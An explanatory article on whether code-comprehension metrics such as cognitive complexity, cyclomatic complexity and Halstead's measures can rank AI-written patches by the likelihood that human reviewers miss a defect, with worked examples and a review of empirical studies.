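# Can Code-Comprehension Metrics Rank AI-Written Patches by the Chance That a Human Reviewer Misses a Defect?

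## Why rank patches by the chance that a reviewer misses a defect

In code review, a developer (the reviewer) reads another developer's proposed change to a program (a patch) before it becomes part of the program. Reviewers look for defects, which are flaws that make the program behave wrongly or insecurely, but they sometimes miss one. A code-comprehension metric is a number calculated from source code to estimate how hard the code is for a person to understand. For example, SonarSource's cognitive complexity metric adds points for breaks in the straight-line flow of the code and extra points for nesting. If defects are harder to find in code that is harder to understand, a team could use such a metric to choose which patches to read most carefully. It is an open question whether this works for AI-written patches.

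### What a reviewer sees and decides

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces formal code review to 1976, when Michael Fagan introduced inspections with assigned roles, meetings and a moderator. Fagan reported that inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began. Open-source projects later dropped the meetings. A developer emailed a patch, which was a text file of changes, and anyone interested could reply. Platforms such as GitHub then put the patch, its description, the discussion and the results of automated checks on one web page, called a pull request. Reviewers now mostly work alone, at times they choose, and leave comments beside particular lines.

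What they read is the diff, a display of the lines that the patch removes and adds. Suppose an online shop refunds orders only in full, and a developer submits a patch to allow partial refunds:

```
  def refund(order, amount):
-     if amount == order.paid and not order.refunded:
+     if amount <= order.paid:
          send_money(order.customer, amount)
          order.refunded = True
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign its replacement. The shop's tests pass because each makes only one refund, but a customer who paid 50 euros can now claim 40 euros twice. The new line is easy to read, and its shorter condition lowers the function's complexity score. To catch the defect, the reviewer has to ask what the deleted words "not order.refunded" used to prevent.

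Approving a patch gives permission to merge it into the main codebase. It records a judgment that the change is acceptable, which is weaker than proof that it is correct. Reviewers also weigh things other than correctness. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) distinguish correctness from "reviewability", which is whether a pull request has enough context, evidence and human accountability to make a reviewer's effort worthwhile. A correct patch can be frustrating to review if it gives no rationale, and a clear explanation and good-looking tests don't guarantee that a patch is correct.

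### Why teams want a ranking

AI agents have made patches easy to produce, and people still read many of them. AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Google, which builds such agents, reports in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that parts of AI research and development are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

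The clearest evidence of strain on reviewers comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90%. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. This suggests that reviewers are running short of attention, but it doesn't prove that they became careless, because a reviewer may read a patch carefully and still approve it without comment.

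Developers report the same thing in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026). Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automated code review, so it has an interest in the bottleneck figure being high.

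A team in this position has to decide which patches to read most carefully. Giving every patch the same ten minutes is probably a poor policy. A ranking would let the team assign its best reviewers, or a slower kind of review, to the patches at the top. Comprehension metrics are attractive here because a tool can compute them in moments from the source code alone, before anyone opens the patch.

### Defect probability and miss probability

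"Risky patch" can mean two things. Defect probability is the chance that a patch contains a defect at all. Miss probability is the chance that the reviewer fails to notice a defect, given that the patch contains one. Multiplying them gives the chance that a defect escapes, meaning that it gets past the reviewer:

escape probability = defect probability × miss probability

(This treats each patch as having at most one defect, which keeps the arithmetic simple.) Two quite different patches can come out equal:

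| | Defect probability | Miss probability | Escape probability | In 1,000 such patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 30% | 20% | 6% | 300 have a defect; reviewers miss 60 |
| Patch B | 10% | 60% | 6% | 100 have a defect; reviewers miss 60 |

A ranking by defect probability puts patch A first, while a ranking by miss probability puts patch B first. The more useful order depends on what the team will do with it. If the team adds a second reviewer who is as likely to miss a defect as the first, and whose misses are independent of the first reviewer's, A's escape probability drops to 1.2% (30% × 20% × 20%) and B's to 3.6%, so the second review removes twice as much risk from A. If the team instead hands the patch to a specialist who misses only 10% of defects in any code, A drops to 3% and B to 1%, so the specialist's time is better spent on B. In practice, the independence assumption is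 doubtful because competent reviewers often miss the same defects. A second ordinary review is therefore less valuable than calculated here, particularly for patches like B.

A metric can predict whether a patch contains a defect without predicting whether a reviewer will miss it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patches with high complexity scores, 300 contain a defect and reviewers miss 90 of them. Among 1,000 patches with low scores, 100 contain a defect and reviewers miss 30. Reviewers miss 30% of the defects in both groups, but more defects get through in the high-scoring group because it has more to begin with. Someone who counted only the bugs that surfaced after release would find three times as many in that group and might conclude that complexity makes reviewers miss defects. Telling these explanations apart requires data on the defects that reviewers caught as well as the ones they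 missed.

Reviewers may instead slow down for tangled code and read less carefully when code looks simple, in which case they could be more likely to miss a defect in a low-scoring patch than in a high-scoring one.

The same ambiguity affects the evidence from companies. He and colleagues found that the rates of reverts (merged changes that developers later undo) and of fixes after merging stayed flat while the load on reviewers doubled. This could mean that neither probability changed much. But the patches may have got better while human reading got worse, or automated reviewers, whose coverage overtook that of human reviewers during the study, may have caught what people would have missed. Some defects may also not have surfaced yet.

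### Correlation, odds ratios, AUC and confounding

Studies of comprehension metrics report their results in a handful of statistics.

A correlation describes how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they always rise together, at −1 one always falls as the other rises, and at 0 there is no consistent trend of the kind the statistic measures. Squaring the ordinary (Pearson) correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. For example, if a complexity score has a correlation of 0.3 with reading time, that relation accounts for 9% of the variation in reading time. A rank correlation compares only the order of the items, not the size of the gaps between them, so it suits a metric used for ranking.

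An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Reviewers miss 60% of defects in patches like B, so the odds of a miss are 60 to 40, or 1.5. They miss 20% in patches like A, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.25, which is 6, even though a miss is only three times as likely. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the chances when the event is rare, but missed defects often aren't rare. Researchers also report odds ratios per point of a score. An odds ratio of 1.1 per point multiplies the odds by about 2.6 over ten points.

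AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen missed defect has a higher score than a randomly chosen caught one, with ties counted as half. Suppose reviewers miss three defects, in code with complexity scores of 20, 12 and 5, and catch four, in code with scores of 15, 8, 6 and 3. The missed defect has the higher score in eight of the twelve possible pairs (four for the 20, three for the 12 and one for the 5), so the AUC is 8/12, or about 0.67. Random scores would average 0.5, and a score that ranked every missed defect above every caught one would get 1.

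A score's AUC depends on which groups the researcher compared. It will generally differ between separating defective patches from sound ones and separating missed defects from caught ones, and only the second AUC bears on miss probability. AUC also measures only ordering, so a score can rank patches very well without showing whether reviewers miss 5% or 50% of the defects at the top of the list.

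Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both of the things being compared and so creates, exaggerates or hides a relation between them. In the study by He and colleagues, developers who adopted AI tools early produced far more pull requests than their colleagues, but they had already done so before adopting the tools, by nearly two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between individuals). A simple comparison of adopters with everyone else would have attributed this existing difference to the tools. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output with the same developer's output in earlier months, and subtracted the general trend among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed.

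Patch size is the obvious confounder for comprehension metrics. A longer patch tends to score higher on complexity, and it also gives a tired reviewer more lines to skim. Complexity and missed defects could then rise together even if complexity had no effect, and a count of changed lines would rank the patches just as well. Staffing can hide a real effect of complexity if a team sends its most complex patches to its most experienced reviewers. Researchers try to handle these problems by comparing patches of similar size or by randomly assigning code to reviewers in an experiment.

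### The assumptions behind a complexity ranking

No published study appears to have scored AI-written patches for complexity and then recorded which of their defects human reviewers missed. The case for a complexity ranking therefore rests on three assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence: that the score reflects how hard the code is to understand, that this difficulty causes reviewers to miss defects, and that both hold for AI-written code.

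Whether complexity causes misses matters even though a ranking needs only prediction, because a relation that holds for some other reason may fail when conditions change. Suppose that at some company the junior developers write the most convoluted code, and busy colleagues approve it with little scrutiny because they know and like the developers. Complexity would predict misses there. Once an agent writes the patches, that reason for the relation is gone, and complexity may no longer predict misses. The relation is more likely to survive a change of author if it exists because the code itself is hard to understand.

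Even so, it may not hold for AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues point out that most research on the signals reviewers rely on dates from a time when it was safe to assume that a human had written a contribution and stood behind it. In human-written code, tangled logic may be a sign that the author was struggling and so more likely to make mistakes, but a language model can write tidy code that solves the wrong problem.

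A complexity score can also be only weakly related to missed defects even when it correlates with difficulty and difficulty correlates with misses. Suppose the first correlation is 0.5 and the second is 0.4. If the score is related to misses only through difficulty, and the relationships are linear, its correlation with misses is the product, 0.2. Without those conditions, it could be anything from about −0.59 to 0.99. For example, code can be difficult because it is deeply nested, which raises the score, or because it depends on business rules that the reviewer doesn't know, which doesn't affect the score. If unfamiliar rules cause most of the misses, while nesting mainly prompts reviewers to slow down and look harder, the correlation could be negative. Reviewers would then be most likely to catch defects in the highest-scoring patches, even though the score still correlates with difficulty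 and difficulty with misses.

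## How cognitive complexity and the older metrics are calculated

Whether a complexity score reflects how hard code is to understand depends first on what goes into the score. The online shop from the refund example might use this function to add up what customers owe on overdue invoices:

```
def overdue_total(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if invoice.sent:
            if invoice.due < today and not invoice.paid:
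                total += invoice.amount
    return total
```

The function goes through the invoices one at a time. It adds an invoice's amount to the total if the shop has sent the invoice, the due date has passed and the customer hasn't paid.

### Cognitive complexity

SonarSource, which makes code-analysis tools, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 as an alternative to cyclomatic complexity, an older metric based on the number of paths through the code. A function's score starts at 0. *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2023) specifies which constructs add points for breaking the code's flow and for nesting. Constructs that make code shorter and easier to read add nothing.

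| Construct | Points | Extra point per level of nesting? | Makes the code inside it one level deeper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if", loop, "switch", "catch", one-line conditional expression | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| "else", "else if" | 1 | No | Yes |
| Run of the same logical operator ("and" or "or") | 1 | No | No |
| "goto", or a jump to a labelled line | 1 | No | No |
| Each function in a cycle of functions that call one another | 1 | No | No |
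| Function defined inside another function | 0 | No | Yes |
| Function itself, "try", "finally", early "return" | 0 | No | No |

In `overdue_total`, the loop adds 1. The first "if" adds 2 because it is inside the loop, and the second adds 3 because it is inside both the loop and the first "if". The "and" adds 1, for a total score of 7. The "not" adds nothing because only logical operators that join two conditions count. If the loop and the two "if"s came one after another instead of being nested, the score would be 4.

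A run of the same logical operator adds one point, however long it is. "a and b and c" adds 1, while "a and b or c" adds 2, because Campbell considers mixed operators harder to follow. An "else" carries no nesting penalty because Campbell reasons that the reader has already made the effort to understand the "if". A function that calls itself gets a point because recursion works like a loop and, as Campbell notes, even some experienced programmers find it difficult.

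Cognitive complexity differs most from cyclomatic complexity in how it treats a "switch", which compares one value with a list of cases. A "switch" adds one point (plus any nesting penalty) however many cases it has. Campbell compares two short methods that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One uses a "switch" to turn a number into a word such as "a couple", and its cognitive complexity is 1. The other adds up prime numbers using two nested loops, an "if" and a jump back to the outer loop, and its cognitive complexity is 7.

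Most programmers would probably agree that the prime-number method is harder, but the weights are a matter of judgment. Campbell describes the rules as "turning programmer intuition into numbers", and the paper reports no experiment showing that an "if" two levels down takes three times the effort of one at the top. The score also covers only control flow, the order in which the program's steps run, so renaming `due` to `x` would make `overdue_total` harder to read without changing its score of 7.

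Tools use the score mainly to flag functions that exceed a limit. LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, a check for C and C++ code, has a default limit of 25. PMD's *Index of code metrics* gives default limits of 15 for a method and 50 for a class. A ranking uses only the order of the scores, so these limits don't affect it.

### Lines of code and cyclomatic complexity

The simplest metric is lines of code, which SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics* defines as the number of lines that contain something other than whitespace and comments. By that definition, `overdue_total` has seven lines of code.

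When McCabe (1976) proposed cyclomatic complexity, some organisations limited the length of program modules, with IBM allowing 50 lines. McCabe objected that a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive "if" statements could have 33.5 million paths through it, and that testers would probably try only a tiny share of them. Counting every path wasn't practical because a loop can make the number infinite, so McCabe counted only the linearly independent paths, a basic set that can be combined to produce all the others.

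To calculate this number, one draws the function as a graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. With *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* separate routines, the cyclomatic complexity is:

v = e − n + 2p

If the two halves of the "and" are separate nodes, the graph of `overdue_total` has seven nodes and ten edges. It is a single routine, so its cyclomatic complexity is 10 − 7 + 2 = 5. For ordinary structured code, counting the conditions and adding one gives the same result. Here the loop, the two "if"s and the "and" make four conditions, and adding one gives five. Nesting doesn't change the result, nor does adding statements that don't branch.

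McCabe counted the "and" because "if a and b" does the same thing as one "if" inside another. Some tools don't count the "and", which would give `overdue_total` a score of 4. SciTools' *McCabe*, a documentation page for another code analyser, lists standard, strict and modified versions of the metric. The strict version counts logical operators, and the modified version counts a whole "switch" as one decision. For Java, PMD also adds a point for statements such as "break" and "continue". Two studies that report cyclomatic complexity may therefore have measured slightly different things.

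### Halstead's metrics, DepDegree and readability models

In 1977 Maurice Halstead proposed a set of metrics that treat a program as a string of tokens. Operators are the tokens that do something, such as "if", "=" and "<", and operands are the names and constants they act on. The formulas use the number of distinct operators (η₁), the number of distinct operands (η₂), and the total occurrences of operators (N₁) and of operands (N₂). If we don't count brackets, commas and colons, `overdue_total` has 11 distinct operators that appear 15 times in total and 10 distinct operands that appear 18 times in total.

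| Metric | Formula | `overdue_total` |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | η = η₁ + η₂ | 11 + 10 = 21 |
| Length | N = N₁ + N₂ | 15 + 18 = 33 |
| Volume | V = N × log₂ η | 33 × 4.39 ≈ 145 |
| Difficulty | D = (η₁ ÷ 2) × (N₂ ÷ η₂) | 5.5 × 1.8 = 9.9 |

Volume is the number of bits needed to encode the program if each token is chosen from the vocabulary. It measures size, so Flater (2018) argues in *‘Software Science’ revisited* that its correlation with lines of code is unsurprising. Difficulty rises with the number of distinct operators and the average number of times each operand is used.

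Halstead also used these numbers to model how programmers think. In his model, a programmer picks each token by something like a binary search through the vocabulary, so the volume is also a count of mental comparisons. Multiplying volume by difficulty gives the mental effort of writing the program, and dividing that effort by 18 mental operations per second gives the time, which is about 80 seconds for `overdue_total`. Halstead chose 18 because it fitted a sample of twelve machine-language programs, and Flater cites earlier work that found no support for the model in cognitive psychology. The counts can still be useful for prediction, but the formulas don't establish that they measure thinking.

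There is also no standard way to count the tokens. *Halstead Complexity Measures*, an encyclopedia article, counts brackets and punctuation as operators in its worked example. Counting them in `overdue_total` raises its volume from 145 to 179 and its difficulty from 9.9 to 12.6.

DepDegree, a metric by Dirk Beyer, measures how data moves through code. For each variable that a statement reads, it counts the places that could have supplied the current value. The last line of `overdue_total` adds 2 to the score, because `total`'s value could come from the line that sets it to 0 or from the line that adds an amount to it. The whole function scores 9.

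DepDegree can distinguish between programs that the other metrics score the same. Peitek, Apel and colleagues scored 16 short Java programs for a brain-imaging experiment in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*. One sorts four numbers and another checks the strength of a hurricane. Both have 17 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 7, but the sorting program has a DepDegree of 61 and the hurricane program has 13. The sorting program repeatedly moves the same few values between variables, and the reader has to remember where each one is.

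Learned readability models get their weights from data. Researchers ask developers to rate how readable pieces of code are, then train a statistical model to predict the ratings from features such as line length, indentation and the words in names. As *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* points out, researchers generally test these models against developers' perceptions of readability. Those perceptions are different from understanding. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, note that developers can find code readable and still struggle to understand it. A model's scores also depend on its raters' preferences and the style of the code they rated, which could matter if AI-written code looks different.

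### Scoring a patch

These metrics apply to functions or files, but a reviewer approves a patch, which may change one line in each of ten functions. To rank patches, a team has to decide which code to score and how to combine the scores.

Suppose the shop's developers submit two patches. The invoice patch adds the second "if", with its "and", to `overdue_total`, which raises the function's cognitive complexity from 3 to 7. It also adds an "if" inside an existing loop in a function that emails reminders, which raises that function's score from 1 to 3. The delivery patch changes one number in a function that scores 9 before and after.

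| Way of scoring the patch | Invoice patch | Delivery patch | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the changed functions | 7 + 3 = 10 | 9 | Invoice |
| Highest-scoring changed function | 7 | 9 | Delivery |
| Increase in the changed functions | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 | Invoice |
| Total for the changed files | 14 | 60 | Delivery |

(The file totals assume that the other functions in the two files score 4 and 51.)

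Each method rests on a different assumption about what the reviewer has to understand. Scoring the increase makes sense if the difficulty lies in the new logic, but it gives 0 to any change that doesn't alter the control flow, even in the middle of a very convoluted function. The increase can also be negative. The refund patch lowered its function's score from 2 to 1, so a ranking by increase would put it below the invoice and delivery patches, despite its defect.

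Scoring the whole function after a change makes sense only if the reviewer has to understand all of it, and sometimes they need to understand far less. In *Questions from our Development Team*, a thread on SonarSource's forum, a company described a patch that changed a web address on one line. SonarQube, SonarSource's main analysis tool, rejected the patch because the surrounding method scored 56 against a limit of 15, even though the patch hadn't changed the score. A SonarSource employee explained that editing the line had made an old warning count as new, and that the tool is meant to get developers to clean up code as they change it. The method's score is a poor guide to how hard the new web address was to check, though this approach may be a sensible way to keep code maintainable.

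The sum has a different weakness because it grows with the number of functions in the patch. This is worst for cyclomatic complexity because every function scores at least 1, so a patch that touches thirty trivial functions gets at least 30 points. Cognitive complexity starts at 0, so the number of functions alone does not raise the total. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* gives the example of a class with three one-line methods, whose total is 3 for cyclomatic complexity and 0 for cognitive complexity. A file total has the further drawback of including code that the patch never touches.

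The choice also changes the order of real patches. *Using Complexity Metrics with Hotspot Analysis to Support Software Sustainability* (Willenbring and Walia, 2022) examined four pull requests from two large scientific-computing projects. For each one, it counted the touched regions of code (mostly functions and classes) whose cyclomatic complexity was at least roughly twice the project's average, and how many of those regions had become more complex. One pull request, which mostly added new code, touched 20 such regions and raised the complexity of 15. Another, which mostly modified existing code, touched 37 and raised the complexity of 10. The two counts therefore rank these pull requests in opposite orders.

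SonarQube's documentation for version 2026.5 lists separate figures for new code for many metrics, including lines of code, but not for cyclomatic or cognitive complexity. In Lorenz's *Analyse cognitive complexity of pull request*, a thread on SonarSource's forum, a developer asked for a cognitive complexity score for a whole pull request, and an employee replied that the feature didn't exist. Anyone who tests whether complexity predicts missed defects therefore has to choose a method, ideally before seeing the results, because trying all four methods and reporting the best would make the metric look more accurate than it is.

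### How closely the metrics follow size and one another

Most of these metrics increase with code length, because longer functions tend to contain more decisions, and they also correlate with one another. *An empirical study of the correlation of cognitive complexity-related code measures* (Lavazza, 2021) examined whether cognitive complexity adds information to the older metrics, and found that a few of them can be used to estimate it fairly accurately.

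The details are in a follow-up, Lavazza (2022), in *An Extended Study of the Correlation of Cognitive Complexity-related Code Measures*. The original study used 3,610 methods from nine open-source Java projects, all with cognitive complexity scores between 5 and 50. Cognitive complexity had a rank correlation of 0.85 with cyclomatic complexity and 0.72 with logical lines of code (a line count that leaves out blank lines and comments). The most accurate models combined cyclomatic complexity, the depth of nesting and the number of lines. With rounded figures, one of them is:

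cognitive complexity ≈ 0.64 × cyclomatic^0.81 × nesting^0.64 × lines^0.16

For `overdue_total`, which has a cyclomatic complexity of 5, three levels of nesting and seven lines, the formula predicts about 6.5, and the true score is 7. (Lavazza describes cyclomatic complexity as leaving out logical operators, which would lower its value to 4 and the prediction to 5.4.) Across the study's methods, the average error was 1.77 points and the average score was 12. Lavazza then applied the same formula to two other large Java projects, Ant and Tomcat, and the average error was 1.98 points.

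A close fit isn't surprising, since cognitive complexity counts decisions and nesting. The metric could still be useful, because a single number that combines the two sensibly could predict difficulty better than either one alone. With a rank correlation of 0.85, the rankings can also still differ on particular functions, especially those with a long "switch" or deep nesting. But if cognitive complexity predicts missed defects, that alone won't show that its particular rules are responsible. A researcher would need to check whether adding it improves a prediction that already uses line count and cyclomatic complexity.

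These metrics are hard to separate, even deliberately. Peitek and colleagues selected their 16 programs to contrast size, vocabulary, control flow and data flow, but couldn't avoid some correlation, partly because each program had to fit on a small screen and be understandable within a minute. The metrics will probably be harder to separate in everyday patches, which nobody has selected for contrast.

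Cognitive complexity may also be too coarse to rank most patches. In Lavazza's data, the median score was 2 or 3 in each of the nine original projects, even after Lavazza removed the methods that scored 0. If patches mostly change ordinary functions like these, many of them will have the same score or differ by a single point. A team could then use cognitive complexity to pick out the few patches that touch very convoluted code, but it would have to rank the rest by something else, such as the number of changed lines.

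## What the metrics predict about understanding code

A complexity ranking needs scores that rise as code gets harder for people to understand. Researchers study this by giving people short pieces of code (snippets) and a task that requires understanding them, such as working out what the code prints. They record how long readers take, how many answers are right, how hard readers say the code was, or physical signs of effort such as brain activity. These measures don't always agree. Correct answers are the most relevant measure for code review, because a reviewer who reads slowly can still catch the defect.

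### Cognitive complexity in ten earlier experiments

Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested cognitive complexity using data from earlier experiments. They searched the literature up to July 2019 for experiments on understanding code and obtained usable data from ten, with 427 snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations. They scored each snippet's cognitive complexity with SonarQube, averaged the readers' results for it, and calculated the correlation between the scores and the averages in each experiment. They then combined the correlations into a weighted average in a meta-analysis.

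| Measure of understanding | Experiments | Snippets | Mean correlation with cognitive complexity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Readers' ratings (higher means easier) | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Time and correctness combined (higher means harder) | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity (lower means more concentration) | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

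If the score reflects difficulty, its correlations with time and the combined measure should be positive and the others negative. The correlation with time is the strongest, at 0.54, and accounts for about 29% of the variation in average reading time between snippets. The correlation with correctness accounts for less than 2%, and its direction varies between experiments. In at least one, readers did considerably better on the higher-scoring snippets.

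The results for the combined measure are less encouraging than they look. Time is one of the measure's two factors, so a metric that predicts time will tend to correlate with it even if the metric predicts correctness poorly. For each snippet, Muñoz Barón and colleagues divided the time by the longest time in the experiment, then multiplied the result by the fraction by which correctness fell short of the best snippet's. A snippet that took half the longest time, with 80% of the best correctness, would get 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

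Most of the snippets were also simple. The median cognitive complexity was between 1 and 7.5 in every experiment, and only two experiments included any snippet above 15, SonarQube's default limit. The meta-analysis therefore gives little information about very convoluted functions, the ones a team would most want the metric to pick out.

### What the readers had to do

Only one of the ten experiments asked people to find bugs. In it, Hofmeister and colleagues gave 72 professional developers six C# snippets with cognitive complexity scores from 1 to 4. Muñoz Barón and colleagues used only the timing data from this experiment, so their data can't show whether people missed more defects in higher-scoring code. Hofmeister and colleagues were studying variable names, and developers found defects 19% faster when the names were full words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. Cognitive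 complexity scores don't depend on variable names, so they can't reflect this effect.

In four of the other experiments, readers worked out a snippet's output. Tracing a loop by hand takes longer than tracing a single statement because the reader has to repeat the steps. Part of the correlation with time may therefore reflect the amount of tracing, which a reviewer who only needs to know what the loop is for might not do. An exam study by Kasto and Whalley, summarised by Muñoz Barón and colleagues, fits this explanation. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated with first-year students' results when they traced code to its output, but not when they explained its purpose in plain English. The exam code was short and the students were beginners, but explaining what code is for is probably closer to reviewing than tracing is.

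Several of the experiments described in *An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure* (Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues, 2022) also dealt with sources of confusion that add no points to the score. Dolado and colleagues found that people understood C code less well when it changed a variable in the middle of a larger expression. Gopstein and colleagues found that certain small code patterns led to a significant rate of misunderstanding, and that removing them helped substantially. The 126 snippets from Gopstein's experiment had a median cognitive complexity of 1, so people can misread code that a complexity ranking would put near the bottom.

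The ten experiments are a rather harsh test of cognitive complexity because their designers deliberately varied things it doesn't count. But patches also contain confusing names and expressions, which a reviewer can misunderstand as easily as a nested loop.

### Predicting whether a particular reader understands

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested 121 metrics in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. They took 50 methods of roughly 30 to 70 lines from ten Java systems, choosing methods that differed as much as possible on the metrics. The 63 participants were mostly students, with 13 professional developers. Each read up to eight methods and could look at related code and search the web. After reading each method, participants clicked a button to say whether they understood it. Those who said they did answered three questions, about the meaning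 of a name, the purpose of a call to another method in the same system, and the purpose of an outside component.

The researchers collected 444 evaluations. After they removed metrics that largely duplicated one another, 73 remained. None correlated more strongly than 0.16, in either direction, with any measure of understanding, and 51 had no correlation above 0.1. The metrics included line count, cyclomatic complexity and nesting, but not SonarSource's cognitive complexity. A participant's years of Java experience correlated with correct answers at 0.13, about as strongly as the best code metrics did.

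These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.54 in the meta-analysis. Scalabrino and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which usually gives smaller numbers than Pearson's correlation. For the meta-analysis, Muñoz Barón and colleagues converted their rank correlations to Pearson's scale, on which 0.16 becomes about 0.25.

The meta-analysis averaged the readers' results for each snippet before calculating anything else. Suppose one reader takes two minutes over a method because she knows the library it uses, and another takes ten because he doesn't. The average of six minutes hides that difference, and a metric only has to predict the average. Scalabrino and colleagues instead tested the metrics against each person's result. In their data, correct answers varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. Averages show how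 hard code is for a typical reader, but a patch usually goes to one or two particular reviewers, and a code metric doesn't measure what they know.

Combining metrics improved the predictions. Trockman and colleagues (2018) reanalysed an earlier version of the data, with 324 evaluations, using a statistical method that selects the most useful metrics and weights them. Their model predicted whether a participant would answer at least two of the three questions correctly, with an AUC of 0.64. Scalabrino and colleagues reached 0.72 with the larger data set and a different method. That is clearly better than chance, but their best model still misclassified a third of the evaluations. The combined models used information about documentation and the reader's experience, so they don't show how well a score based on code alone could predict understanding.

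Reading time was harder to predict. The best model's predictions correlated with the actual times at only 0.18, and the models were typically wrong by about two minutes when the average reading took less than two and a half minutes.

### Whether cognitive complexity improves on older metrics

Muñoz Barón and colleagues didn't compare cognitive complexity with simpler metrics, so their result could simply mean that longer code takes longer to read. Lavazza and colleagues made this comparison with the same ten data sets. They calculated each snippet's line count, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth, as well as Halstead's metrics where their tool could. For each metric, they trained a model on all but one snippet in a data set, predicted the result for the remaining snippet, and repeated this for every snippet.

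They expressed the average error as a percentage of the average result. In one experiment, for example, students took an average of 90.5 seconds per snippet, and the predictions from cognitive complexity were off by an average of 28.8 seconds, or 32%. Cognitive complexity outperformed every other available metric on only one of the 13 measures of time in the ten data sets, and it never gave the most accurate predictions of correctness.

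Cognitive complexity usually predicted understanding about as well as older metrics did. Lavazza and colleagues compared it with cyclomatic complexity on 29 measures of time, correctness, ratings and brain activity. The difference was negligible for 23 measures, while cognitive complexity was slightly better for four and cyclomatic complexity for two. Compared with line count, cognitive complexity was better for four measures, worse for five and negligibly different for 20. Adding it to models that already used several older metrics made almost no difference.

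The cognitive complexity of the methods in Scalabrino's experiment ranged from 0 to 46. On these methods, the error in predicting time was 50% for cognitive complexity and 65% for cyclomatic complexity, so cognitive complexity's rules about nesting may help when the code is more varied. But line count did almost as well as cognitive complexity, with an error of 52%.

Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) then tried a more realistic task in *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*. They gave three master's students 32 faulty methods from two open-source Java projects. The faults were real ones that the projects had since fixed. The students had to find and correct each fault, with no time limit. Each method came with tests that showed whether the correction worked. The corrections were trivial, so the students spent nearly all their time understanding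 the code and locating the fault.

The methods had an average cognitive complexity of 16.5, far above the averages in the earlier experiments, and took an average of 28 minutes each. When a single metric was used to predict this time, the average error ranged from 26.9% for cyclomatic complexity to 31.9% for Halstead's volume. Cognitive complexity had an error of 31.3%, or 8.8 minutes. Combining several metrics didn't improve on the best single one.

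An error of 30% should be compared with the error of guessing without a metric. The students' times had a standard deviation of 11.8 minutes. If the times followed a bell curve, someone who guessed the average for every method would be wrong by about 9.4 minutes, or 33%. The times didn't follow a bell curve exactly, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the metrics added little.

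Part of the problem is again that readers differ. The three students had similar training and nearly identical average times, but one took 77 minutes on a method that took another 30. No score calculated from the code alone could have predicted both times. But three students are too few to show how much of the variation in a normal team comes from the people and how much from the code.

### Brain activity and eye movements

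Time and test questions measure only the outcome of reading, so some researchers have tried to measure the effort directly. Peitek and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen in the brain. They gave 19 students up to 60 seconds to work out what each of the 16 short Java programs described earlier would print. The students took an average of 32 seconds per program and got 72% right.

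The researchers compared four main metrics with the students' results and with activity in two brain regions that become quieter when people concentrate. The correlations are again Kendall's.

| Metric | Time taken | Correctness | Activity in the two regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.22 | −0.46 | −0.30 and −0.39 |
| Halstead | 0.24 | −0.45 | −0.30 and −0.42 |
| DepDegree | 0.26 | −0.41 | −0.24 and −0.29 |
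| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.05 and 0.04 |

Students concentrated harder and made more mistakes on programs that were longer, had a larger vocabulary or moved more data between variables. Cyclomatic complexity, the number of paths through a program, made almost no difference. DepDegree, which measures data flow between variables, did better at distinguishing the hurricane and sorting programs, which have the same cyclomatic complexity. The sorting program has a much higher DepDegree, and students found it harder. 79% got it right, in an average of 41.4 seconds, while every student got the hurricane program right, in an average of 21.5 seconds. But DepDegree isn't reliable either. Only 32% got the hardest program right, which searches for one piece of text inside another, although its DepDegree is less than half that of the sorting program.

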